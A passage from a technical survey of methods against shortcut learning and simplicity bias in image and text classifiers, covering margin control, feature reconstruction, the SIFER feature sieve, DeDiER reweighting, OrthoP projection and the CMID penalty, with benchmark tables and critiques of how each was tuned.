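They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and the language model BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. They compared the four losses with ERM and two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice gives extra weight in the second round to examples the first model got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to guess each example's group, then trains a second model to represent examples of the same class similarly, whatever their group.

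The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell comes from tuning with group labels on the validation set. The second comes from tuning without group labels, using average accuracy over the classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
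| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Margin control beats both two-stage methods on every dataset when no group labels are used for tuning, but its lead is clear only on Waterbirds when they are. It also trains faster. An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes with margin control or ERM, 80 with Just Train Twice and 180 with Correct-n-Contrast.

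Spectral decoupling beats ERM by 8.6 points on CelebA, much less than the 43 points Pezeshki and colleagues reported. Most of the difference comes from ERM doing better after Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay. Only two of the eight combinations they tried took ERM above 60% on CelebA, while every margin-control loss stayed above 70% on all eight once its own settings were tuned. In the best ERM run, the loss was about 0.4 both on examples that fit the shortcut and on those that contradict it. Puli and colleagues think that a high learning rate and strong weight decay keep margins from growing, and so have an effect like margin control.

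Each result averages only two runs, and the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 points. The losses had separate settings for each class, because over 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. Some of the gain may therefore come from treating the classes differently, as with the CelebA result for spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues did not run a randomization test to check which features the networks used.

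CelebA also does not quite fit the theory, because some of its labels are wrong. When Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut by training on equal numbers from each group, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%, and many of the errors were blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control helped anyway, so it does not seem to need a perfect core feature in practice.

### When the core signal varies

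Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found a case in which networks trained with margin control still rely on the shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, they study linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut holds. Unlike in the task of Puli and colleagues, examples are scattered around the centre of their cluster in every direction, so a linear model cannot give them all the same margin.

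They show that as the logit penalty gets stronger, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would give. This is because a strong penalty keeps every margin m near zero, where the logistic loss is approximately the straight line log 2 − m/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² gives, up to a constant, (λ/2)(m − 1/(2λ))², which is a squared error with a target margin of 1/(2λ).

Squared-error training makes a model rely on the shortcut when the data vary within clusters. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight on cluster k's direction is π‖μ‖ / (v + π‖μ‖²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. For example, suppose one cluster has 45% of the data, another has 5%, and both centres are at distance 1. With no variance, both directions get a weight of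 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the larger cluster's direction dominates.

Lim and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network on four clusters in a plane. By λ = 1, its boundary matched the squared-error one, and the penalty made no difference when the network was trained with squared error. The theory shows that a preference for large margins is only one cause of shortcut learning. It covers linear models and the limit of a very strong penalty, so it does not show that a moderate penalty fails on photographs.

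### Rebuilding features from the logits

A different approach starts from the last layer, which turns the final hidden layer's activations into logits. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks do learn complex features but store many more copies of the simple ones. A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR as *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

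A network with 32 final hidden units was trained on images of the digits 1 and 5 with mostly red and mostly green backgrounds. The two colour ranges overlapped, so shape was the better predictor. Yet 26 of the units had a correlation above 90% with colour, and only 4 had one with shape.

The number of copies of a feature matters because of the same preference for small weights. Suppose the last layer receives d copies of one feature and a single copy of another feature that is equally predictive. The max-margin solution gives each of these d+1 inputs a weight of 2/(d+1). With five copies, the copied feature gets a total weight of 1.67 and the other feature gets 0.33.

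The remedy is to require that a second, small model, the decoder, can rebuild the activations from the logits. If f(x) is the list of activations, W the last layer's weights and φ the decoder, the added loss is

‖f(x) − φWᵀf(x)‖

where Wᵀf(x) are the logits. There are far fewer logits than activations, so the last layer has to pack as much as possible into them. Five copies of a feature take no more room than one, because the decoder can rebuild them all from the same number. The remaining room can hold other features, and logits that left those out would make their units hard to rebuild.

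The theorem uses the largest reconstruction error of any unit, so a feature in a single unit counts as much as one with 500 copies. Addepalli and colleagues prove that, with this error, the copies together get the same weight as the single feature. Summing squared errors over the units would favour the copied feature again. In their experiments, they tried both the largest error and the sum of absolute errors.

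Training has three stages:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer together with the decoder, using the usual loss plus the reconstruction loss.
3. Freeze the last layer and fine-tune the rest of the network on the same two losses.

The last layer stays frozen in the third stage. Otherwise, the network could satisfy the reconstruction loss by filling all its units with one simple feature, which is easy to reconstruct.

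### Ten classes of stacked pictures

Addepalli and colleagues extended the stacked pictures to ten classes by pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 category, with the two perfectly correlated as in the original. They used separate ResNet-18s for the digit and the photograph and combined their outputs in a final layer. To measure how well the model uses the photograph, they replaced the digit's activations with their average over all digits.

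| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
|---|---|
| ERM | 51.9% |
| ERM, last layer retrained in the ordinary way | 52.7% |
| Last layer retrained with reconstruction | 59.1% |
| All three stages | 68.1% |
| All three stages, last layer not frozen in the third | 62.1% |
| ERM on pictures with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

They also measured how much the ERM network had learned about the photographs by retraining its last layer on pictures with shuffled digits, which forces that layer to use the photograph. Accuracy rose to 65.1%. So the last layer had been ignoring useful features, but most of the gap to 88.5% came from features the network had never learned. After all three stages, the same test gave 77.4%, so the third stage had improved the features themselves.

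This test is easier than the one Shah and colleagues used. The separate networks guarantee that half of the activations come from the photograph. An average digit also gives the model no information, whereas a digit from the wrong class would push it towards a wrong answer.

Addepalli and colleagues tested natural shifts on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. A model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a kind it has not seen. They chose settings without using the test domain. The three stages raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%. The gain was largest on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from cameras in different places (46.1% to 54.1%), and almost zero on VLCS (77.5% to 77.6%). On DomainNet, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 45.1%, but their detailed results include a second ERM figure of 44.0%, and the gain over that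 is only about one point. Combining the method with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training, raised SWAD's average from 66.9% to 67.9%.

On three of these datasets, retraining only the last layer averaged 69.3% with a linear decoder and 67.6% with a two-layer one. A more powerful decoder can rebuild the activations from less information, so the last layer doesn't have to preserve as much.

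### What each method needs

Margin control needs training examples on which the shortcut fails, and the stacked pictures contain none. Its guarantee also assumes a core feature that fits every label, although the CelebA result suggests that a few wrong labels do little harm.

Reconstruction can work on the stacked pictures, but in the second stage it can only reweight features that ERM has already learned. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), methods that retrain the last layer on held-out data likewise succeed only if ERM has learned the core feature as well as the shortcut.

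Reconstruction also does not distinguish core features from shortcuts. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on white swans and black bears and tested on black swans and polar bears. If colour and shape have equal weight and equally strong signals, as in their theorem, the two cancel on a black swan and the model has to guess. Guessing is better than calling it a bear, but to get it right the model would need to give shape more weight than colour, and nothing in the training pictures favours shape. The reconstruction loss would also push learned features that are irrelevant to the task into the logits, and Addepalli and colleagues leave open what happens when there are many of them.

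## The feature sieve: erasing early-layer features during training

Reconstruction keeps the simple feature in the network and helps the network learn others as well. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) proposed erasing the simple feature during training instead. Their method, SIFER, is based on the assumption that a network learns simple features quickly, computes them in the layers nearest the input and passes them on to every later layer, where they keep more complex features from developing. If a small network can pick out a feature from an early layer, SIFER treats that feature as a candidate for erasure, and nobody has to name it beforehand.

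### Predicting the label, then forgetting it

The main network is a ResNet-18, which consists mostly of four successive modules with two blocks of layers each. SIFER attaches a small auxiliary network, A, to the end of one of the first three modules. Call the part of the main network up to that point M. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. On every batch of images, the main network trains on its usual loss, and A learns to predict the same labels from the output of M. The loss on A's predictions should change only A's own weights, so that A finds the label information in M without adding to it.
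2. On every F-th batch, SIFER adds a forgetting loss. It keeps A frozen and changes only M, so that A's predictions move towards equal probability for every class.

If p is A's prediction for an image and n is the number of classes, the forgetting loss is the cross-entropy between p and the uniform distribution:

L_forget = −(1/n) Σ_c log p_c

It is lowest when every p_c equals 1/n. The total loss on a batch is

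L = α₁ L_main + α₂ L_aux + α₃ L_forget

with the last term present only on every F-th batch. The published pseudocode simply adds the three losses and takes one step, so anyone who implements it has to add the rules about which weights each loss may change.

The forgetting loss gives weight to examples that have little effect in ordinary training. With two classes and an auxiliary logit s, its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − 1/2, which is zero when A gives both classes equal probability and approaches 1/2 in size as A becomes more confident. At a logit of 5 in favour of the correct class, the usual loss has a slope of 0.007 and the forgetting loss a slope of 0.49. Stacked pictures that a network classifies easily from the digit therefore keep changing the early layers.

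Erasure can't be complete, though. The layers above M receive only what M passes on, so if M dropped all information about the label, the main network could not classify anything either. SIFER needs a middle state, in which A can no longer use the digit but the upper layers can still use the vehicle. Five settings have to find it. Tiwari and Shenoy fixed α₁ at 10 and searched over the rest, with these results on four image benchmarks (they tuned twice on Biased Activity Recognition, or BAR):

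| Setting | BAR, tuned on training-like images | BAR, tuned on shifted images | CelebA | NICO | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A (module 1 to 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Depth of A (1 to 9 blocks) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Auxiliary weight α₂ | 2 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgetting weight α₃ | 4.5 | 3 | 15 | 75 | 4.5 |
| Interval F (batches) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

A's position and depth determine how complex a feature it can find. A later position gives it more processed input, and a greater depth lets it compute more. The forgetting weight controls how strongly SIFER suppresses what A has found. The interval between forgetting steps keeps prediction and forgetting from interfering with each other. It probably also matters because M could satisfy a forgetting step just by encoding the digit in a way that A can't currently detect. The batches in between let A learn to find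 the digit again.

Tiwari and Shenoy say the position and depth of the auxiliary network A limit the complexity of the features SIFER erases, but the tuned values make this hard to believe for some datasets. On ImageNet-9, A has four blocks, while the main network has only two above the point where A is attached. On BAR with training-like tuning, A and the main network above that point each have four. An auxiliary network that deep should be able to extract most of the features the upper layers can, including complex ones. If complex features survive on these datasets, it is probably because the main loss, with a weight of 10, preserves them on every batch, while forgetting acts on one batch in 70.

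### What the layers contain and what the network uses

Tiwari and Shenoy trained a network (a ResNet-50, according to the figure's caption) on the stacked pictures and measured decodability, the accuracy with which a linear classifier can predict a feature from one layer's activations. They measured it at each layer throughout training. With ERM, the vehicle was partly decodable in the earlier layers but less so in the later ones, where the digit dominated. With SIFER, the digit became harder to decode in the early layers, and the vehicle became easier to decode in the later ones.

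The fading under ERM fits a theoretical result. Tsoy and Konstantinov found in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) that when simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network effectively loses all the others. In their experiments, this seemed to include the random features it had at initialization.

Even if a feature is decodable, the network may not use it to make its prediction. To check this, Tiwari and Shenoy ran the randomization test on the stacked pictures and on a version of coloured digits with only 0s and 1s, in which colour always matched the digit. The table gives accuracy in percent after they randomized one of the two features. Chance is 50%.

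| Data | Training | Simple feature randomized | Complex feature randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ERM | 57.0 | 92.2 |
| Coloured digits | SIFER | 99.5 | 58.1 |
| Stacked pictures | ERM | 58.1 | 100 |
| Stacked pictures | SIFER | 62.4 | 48.9 |

On coloured digits, SIFER works as intended, and the network switches from colour to shape. On the stacked pictures, it completely removed the network's reliance on the digit, but accuracy from the vehicle rose by only 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6 across runs. The network therefore learned little about the vehicles, even though they are learnable, since GoogLeNet reached about 95% on them alone.

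Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings behind these numbers using a validation set in which they had randomized the simple feature. When they randomized the complex feature there instead, the same search produced networks that relied on the simple one. With the complex feature random, these networks reached 99.6% accuracy on coloured digits and 99.8% on stacked pictures. Tiwari and Shenoy present this as an advantage, because the simple feature may be the right one and SIFER lets the user choose through the validation data. So the choice between digit and vehicle came from the validation set, and the training step did not require either one.

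### Results on photographs

The photographic benchmarks include BAR and CelebA hair colour. NICO shows each animal in seven settings during training and three additional settings at validation and test. ImageNet-9 sorts a subset of ImageNet into nine broad classes that correlate with texture. ImageNet-A contains photographs that models trained on ImageNet misclassify, and Tiwari and Shenoy used it as a shifted test for networks trained on ImageNet-9. They ran SIFER with five random seeds, starting each run from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

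Accuracy is again in percent. The CelebA row covers only images that contradict the gender shortcut.

| Test data | Data for tuning | ERM | Best other method | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | A fifth of the training images | 35.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 ± 1.8 |
| BAR | A fifth of the test images | 51.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 ± 0.4 |
| CelebA | Validation images with gender labels | 52.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 ± 1.3 |
| NICO | Validation images with unseen settings | 75.9 | 88.7 | 86.2 ± 0.9 |
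| ImageNet-9 | The same images as the test | 90.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet-9 validation images | 24.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 ± 0.8 |

SIFER's gains over ERM are large everywhere, but mostly small over the best competitor. On CelebA, the best competitor that used no gender labels in training was LWBC, which trains a committee of classifiers to find the images that contradict the shortcut and gives those images more weight. LWBC scored 87.2%, within a standard deviation of SIFER's 88.0%. Methods that used gender labels were close behind SIFER on these images, but one of them, EnD, had higher accuracy averaged over all groups (91.2% against 89.0%). On NICO, SIFER beat everything except NAS-OoD, a search over network architectures that Tiwari and Shenoy consider unfair to compare with the other methods.

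Tiwari and Shenoy's headline result is on ImageNet-A, where their table shows 39.98% for SIFER and 35.97% for LWBC, a gain of 4.01 points, or 11.1% of LWBC's score. They give the relative gain as 11.1% in their list of contributions but as 11.4% in their abstract, including the one published with the conference version.

The claimed 4% relative gain on ImageNet-9 is also measured against LWBC, which scored 94.03%. The best earlier method, CaaM, scored 95.7%, so the gain over it is about 2 points. The ImageNet-9 score is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the same validation images used to choose the settings. SIFER's starting weights were also trained on ImageNet, which includes ImageNet-9, so any baseline that started from random weights was at a disadvantage in both ImageNet rows.

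SIFER can be trained without information about which attributes are spurious, as Tiwari and Shenoy stress. But tuning it on CelebA used gender labels, as tuning had for spectral decoupling, because they chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the groups formed by hair colour and gender.

### Tuning on data that share the shortcut

Tiwari and Shenoy use validation error to decide how much SIFER should erase. They argue that SIFER should at least match ordinary training, because the search includes settings with almost no forgetting. This holds for accuracy on the validation data. If the validation pictures, like the training pictures, always show climbers on rock, a network that recognizes rock loses no validation accuracy, so validation error gives no reason to erase rock. If the background predicts the activity better than the person does, the search should favor settings that keep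 the background features.

On BAR, Tiwari and Shenoy tuned methods both with and without a sample of the shifted data. SIFER reached 72.1% with validation images from the test set, which shows the same activities against different backgrounds, and 65.8% with validation images from the training set. ERM lost far more without the shifted images, dropping 16.5 points. The ranking of methods is also less clear without them. SIFER's lead over the next method, an ensemble of classifiers trained to have different input gradients, was then 1.4 points, less than SIFER's own standard deviation.

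Tuning on validation images that resembled the training data gave a forgetting weight of 4.5 on every 70th batch, while tuning on shifted images gave a weight of 3 on every 30th. Averaged over batches, these weights are 0.064 and 0.1, so tuning on shifted images led to about one and a half times as much forgetting. This is the expected direction, because forgetting a shortcut should help less on validation images that share it, but two searches are little evidence.

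SIFER reached 65.8% on BAR without using any shifted data, 14 points above ERM tuned on test images. One possible reason is that backgrounds in BAR vary enough that a network relying on them alone makes mistakes even on held-out training images, so using the person as well improves validation accuracy. The pretrained weights may also have helped, since the network already had features for people and objects and did not have to learn them after the erasure. Neither would help with the stacked pictures, where the digit predicts the label almost perfectly and the networks were not pretrained. SIFER's settings for ImageNet-A also came from unshifted data, and there it did best relative to its competitors. Choosing what data to tune on is a problem for most methods in this field.

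### Should the easily decoded feature go?

SIFER treats early decodability as a sign that a feature is spurious. Later work gives reasons to doubt each step of that inference.

Dependence on a shortcut may not arise in a network's early layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, and let them share some blocks of layers. By varying which blocks were exposed to the shortcut, it measured how much each block contributed to the extra errors that the shortcut caused on clean data. No single block accounted for these errors. The networks generally encoded the shortcut first and then, mostly in the final layer, stopped using the core feature.

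The layers that encoded the shortcut depended strongly on which shortcut it was. Networks encoded a small digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs in relatively early layers, and gender in CelebA in late ones. In a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CelebA, the last module before the final layer accounted for 64.5% of the encoding, the module before it for 23%, and everything earlier for about 7%. SIFER worked best on CelebA when applied after the second module, so its forgetting loss could only change the layers that contributed that 7%. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test SIFER, and their networks trained with different optimizer settings, but the comparison suggests that SIFER's gain on CelebA does not come simply from removing gender where the network comes to rely on it.

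*Debiasify* (2024) reports that gender was generally easier to decode from shallow layers than from deep ones. Early layers retain nearly all the information in an image, so they can contain a feature before training has given that feature much influence on the prediction. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers must suit the dataset and the architecture. SIFER does this to some extent by searching over positions.

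Time of learning doesn't cleanly separate shortcuts from core features either. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network with a linear shortcut and a core feature that no linear rule can express. An easier shortcut makes the core feature emerge later, as SIFER's account would predict. But the network need not learn the two features in separate phases, so erasing whatever it learned early could also remove part of the core feature. In the paper's experiments, the network kept the shortcut after learning the core feature, so continued training alone did not remove it. When the strength of the correlation stayed constant, separate parts of the network carried the two features.

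How easily a network learns a feature is also a poor guide to whether that feature is spurious. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) notes that most debiasing methods that don't use bias labels assume that spurious attributes are easier and that networks learn them first, and argues that such methods fall short on biases in real data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found that the best level of simplicity bias varies across image tasks, so the best amount of erasure should vary too.

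Erasing a real shortcut lowers accuracy on some images when the core feature is weak. *Peel, Don't Whack* neutralized four planted shortcuts one at a time, and accuracy on the worst group rose from zero to 70.9% once all four were gone. But groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, mostly at the last step, because the remaining shortcuts had been helping the network classify images where the core feature was misleading. SIFER's forgetting loss cannot distinguish such useful redundancy from harmful reliance, so validation error is the only check.

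### From erasing to reweighting

The next method from the sieve's lead author reweighted examples instead of erasing features. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) kept the auxiliary network on an early layer but used its mistakes to decide which examples to weight more heavily. The method is for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher".

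Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA for one epoch and then fitted linear classifiers to each layer. Classifiers on the early layers got nearly all the minority images wrong, while the one on the final layer already got many of them right. Early-layer errors are therefore a very sensitive sign of shortcut reliance, but not at all a specific one. Only 10% to 20% of the misclassified examples belonged to the worst group, and the rest were hard for some other reason. This lack of specificity is also a problem for SIFER's assumption, because what can be decoded from an early layer depends on much besides the shortcut.

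Confidence helps to separate the two kinds of mistakes, since early layers tend to be more confident when the shortcut misleads them. The method, called DeDiER, gives an example a weight of 1 if the auxiliary prediction is correct, and otherwise a weight of

exp(β · c^α)

where c is the gap between the two highest predicted probabilities. With β = 4, a completely confident mistake has a weight of about 55. The weights multiply the student's loss for matching the teacher, and DeDiER updates them every epoch.

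On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 84.9% for plain distillation and 87.5% for DeTT, the strongest competitor. On CelebA it was 89.6%, compared with 84.4% for plain distillation and 89.5% for DeTT. The teacher was trained with Group DRO, which needs group labels, and the researchers used worst-group accuracy on validation data to tune the method and decide when to stop training. Much of the robustness therefore comes from group labels, and the early readouts add about 5 points to plain distillation.

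Reweighting also loses the main advantage of SIFER, which can work even when the shortcut succeeds on every training example. On the stacked pictures, an auxiliary network would classify every training image correctly from the digit, so every weight would be 1 and DeDiER would reduce to plain distillation.

Other successors also build on the idea that shortcuts show up early, but in different ways. *Debiasify* clusters the images of each class by their activations in a shallow layer, assuming that the clusters reflect the bias. It then trains that layer to bring the clusters together and to resemble a deeper layer's representation of the class. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for shortcuts early in training rather than in early layers. It trains a copy of the network for one epoch, treats the copy's predictions as bias labels, and uses them to extract from an ordinarily trained network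 a subnetwork that relies less on the bias. On CelebA, the subnetworks clearly beat the full network on an unbiased test set and were competitive with Learning from Failure and LWBC, though the reported results come from the three best seeds.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) identifies spurious features by scatter instead of simplicity. It observes that examples affected by a spurious feature are more widely scattered in the network's feature space, uses that scatter to identify the feature, and then learns a transformation that removes it. It reports a gain of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM on image and text benchmarks. The method assumes that spurious features produce more scatter, rather than that the simple feature is the wrong one, and this assumption would need testing on data where the core feature is the scattered one.

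## Projecting out dominant directions and training against a simpler model

Tiwari and Shenoy erase simple features from a network while it is still training. Other methods train one model to the end, identify what it relies on, and then train a second model to avoid relying on the same things. To represent what the first model relies on, they can use its predictions or the input directions that affect its output.

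### Networks that depend on a few directions

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias without having to name features such as digits or vehicles. Let P project an input onto a small number of directions, and let P⊥ project it onto all the others. A model f has the bias if, for any two examples x₁ and x₂,

f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁)

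and if another model trained only on P⊥x still reaches high accuracy. The first condition is a general form of the randomization test. The mixed input takes a few directions from one example and everything else from another, and the output hardly changes. The second condition excludes the harmless case in which the other directions contain nothing useful.

They prove that a network with one hidden layer ends up this way under certain conditions. The network is infinitely wide and starts in the "rich" regime, where the initial weights are scaled so that training forms new features. (The theory of gradient starvation covers the opposite regime, in which the weights barely move.) Within each class, the input coordinates vary independently. One coordinate, which I'll write as a, separates the classes with a single cut and is always at least γ away from zero. No other coordinate can do that, but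 at least one of them separates the classes perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, the network's output works out to

f = [r(1 + γa) − r(1 − γa)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

where r(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Only a appears in the formula, however many other coordinates also predict the label perfectly.

This result is much more general than the earlier theorem of Shah and colleagues, which covered one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise. It still requires the linear coordinate to be strong as well as simple. The condition γ ≥ 1 puts that coordinate on at least the same scale as the others, whose values include −1, 0 and 1.

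To test this on real images, Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 output features. On a two-class version of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, a single direction in these features largely determined the network's prediction. When they combined one image's component along this direction with another image's components along the other 2,047, the prediction matched the first image's label 89.9% of the time and the second's 49.5% of the time. On Waterbirds, using three directions, the figures were 91.5% and 62.5% (the classes are unequal in size, so chance is above 50%). The other directions still had some effect, since swapping them changed the logits by 25% to 39% across four datasets.

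### Training a second model on what is left

Their method, OrthoP, trains a first model, projects the top few principal components of its first-layer weights out of the input, and trains a second model on the result. It then averages the two models' logits. On data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the first model depends only on the linear coordinate and the second only on the other coordinates, so their outputs are independent within each class. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) instead train the models together and penalize overlap between the models' input gradients.

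Morwani and colleagues measure the difference between two models in two ways. Mistake diversity is

1 − (examples both models get wrong) / (examples the more accurate model gets wrong)

so it is zero when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one. The logit correlation is the correlation between the two models' logits within a class, averaged over classes. The table compares a pair trained independently with an OrthoP pair, in percent.

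| Data | Mistake diversity, independent pair | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Logit correlation, independent pair | Logit correlation, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9 | 21.2 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6 | 11.4 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | 2.9 | 14.5 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| Stacked pictures | 0.0 | 5.6 | 99.8 | 78.7 |

OrthoP produces more diverse pairs on every dataset, but the models are far from independent. Even in the best case, the second model repeats almost four fifths of the stronger model's mistakes. The figure of 5.6 for the stacked pictures has a standard deviation of 7.9, probably because models with 99.7% accuracy make too few mistakes to compare reliably.

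Morwani and colleagues then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the ResNet-50 features and found that the OrthoP pair's accuracy was much more robust than the independent pair's. This is a fairly mild distribution shift. Noise makes every feature less reliable, so averaging two partly independent predictions helps. But if a shortcut is reversed, one model's predictions become systematically wrong, and the average then depends on which model is more confident.

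### Projecting every layer

Yunis applies the same idea to all the layers of a network, over many rounds. The first round is ordinary training. Afterwards, the method takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W, stores the k strongest input directions as the columns of a matrix V, reinitializes the network and trains it again. At each step it changes the gradient to

∇W ← ∇W (I − VVᵀ)

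and does the same to the weights, because momentum could otherwise reintroduce the blocked directions. Each later round adds k more directions to V. In the first layer, this is essentially OrthoP, because removing a direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the input.

The experiment used the stacked pictures, a four-layer network, k = 3 and 2,000 epochs per round. Training error stayed near zero in every round, so there was always another way to fit the data. Validation error rose from round to round as the networks came to rely on the vehicles, which are harder to generalize from than digits. Yunis also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the vehicle from the networks' middle layers, and it did substantially worse on five networks from early rounds than on five from late rounds.

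The method selects which feature to drop without validation data. But it has no rule for when to stop, and a network from a late round is less accurate on the original distribution, so the round to use has to be chosen some other way.

The method did not scale to larger image networks. Yunis trained linear classifiers on the combined representations of several networks and tested them out of distribution. Ensembles built by projection did no better than ensembles of independently trained networks. One possible reason is that the directions stored for a hidden layer are defined by the outputs of the layer below, and those outputs may represent different features in a reinitialized network. Blocking the old directions would then not necessarily block the old feature.

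Another approach, which penalizes networks for treating the same pairs of examples as similar, worked better on images. Yunis measures this overlap with a statistic called CKA, and ensembles trained with the penalty beat independently trained ones by a substantial margin in the same kind of test. On out-of-distribution text, none of four ways of making language models differ, including the CKA penalty, gave a significant improvement over independently trained ensembles, although Yunis writes that the benefits of diversity losses extend to language modelling.

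### Penalizing dependence on a simple model

Both projection methods assume that a feature corresponds to a few linear directions. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, avoid this by working with predictions. They train a deliberately simple model, Mₛ, on the task, and then train the main model, M, to minimize

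(1/n) Σ ℓ(M(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ I(M; Mₛ | Y)

CMID's second term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much one model's prediction helps you predict the other's once you know the label. Conditioning on the label matters because two good classifiers will agree on most examples simply by being right.

For discrete predictions m and m′, the conditional mutual information is

I = Σ_y p(y) Σ_{m,m′} p(m, m′ | y) · log [ p(m, m′ | y) / (p(m | y) p(m′ | y)) ]

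Suppose the simple model misclassifies 10% of the examples in each class. If the main model copies its predictions, I is 0.325 (with natural logarithms). If the main model is right on every example, I is zero.

Counting predictions gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually changes no prediction. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore replace each prediction with a soft version, 1/(1 + e^(−T(q − 0.5))), where q is the model's predicted probability of class 1. They estimate p(m, m′ | y) by multiplying the two models' soft predictions and averaging over the examples in a class. On Colored MNIST they set T to 12.5. The exact mutual information fell during training with the penalty and rose under ERM.

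With two classes, this estimate is zero exactly when the soft predictions of the two models are uncorrelated within each class. If the simple model is almost certain of the right answer on every example, as a model that reads the digits would be on the stacked pictures, its outputs barely vary within a class and there is hardly any penalty. Vasudeva and colleagues partly rule this out by defining a simple model as one that can't reach a small training loss. The method did work on two-dimensional slab data where the linear feature was perfectly predictive. The resulting network used both features and had a larger margin, presumably because the linear model was less sure about points near its boundary. Just Train Twice failed on this data because its first model made no mistakes to learn from.

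### When is the simple feature the shortcut?

CMID, like the sieve, assumes that shortcuts are simple, and Vasudeva and colleagues tested this assumption. On Colored MNIST, a linear model identified the colour 100% of the time and the digit class 86.6% of the time. On Waterbirds, a shallow convolutional network scored 78.4% on backgrounds and 60.4% on birds, while a ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on birds. On CelebA, a shallow network did about equally well on gender (88.3%) and hair colour (84.3%), so the assumption fails there. The test requires labels for the suspected shortcut.

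The simple model should also be able to learn the spurious feature but not the core one. On Waterbirds, a shallow convolutional network worked best. A linear model could not recognize backgrounds well enough, and a ResNet also learned something about the birds, so the penalty discouraged the core feature too. Every choice still beat ERM on worst-group accuracy.

They reach the same conclusion in theory for a linear model with d core features and one shortcut, each with Gaussian noise. If the conditional mutual information is limited to ½ log(1 + c²), each core feature gets at least σ₂/(c√d·σ₁) times the shortcut's weight, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels of the core features and the shortcut. With one core feature, equal noise and c = 0.1, that is a factor of ten. The result assumes that the shortcut is a stronger signal than any single core feature, so that the simple model relies on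 it. If a core feature were stronger, the simple model would rely on that instead, and the penalty would push the main model towards the shortcut.

On Colored MNIST, where the best possible score is 75%, CMID reached 68.9% when colour was mostly misleading, against 16.4% for ERM and 64.6% for Just Train Twice. A harder version adds the position of a small patch as a second shortcut, independent of colour. On that version, CMID scored 59.4%, ERM 14.0% and Just Train Twice 56.2%. A linear model can use both colour and position, so one penalty covers both.

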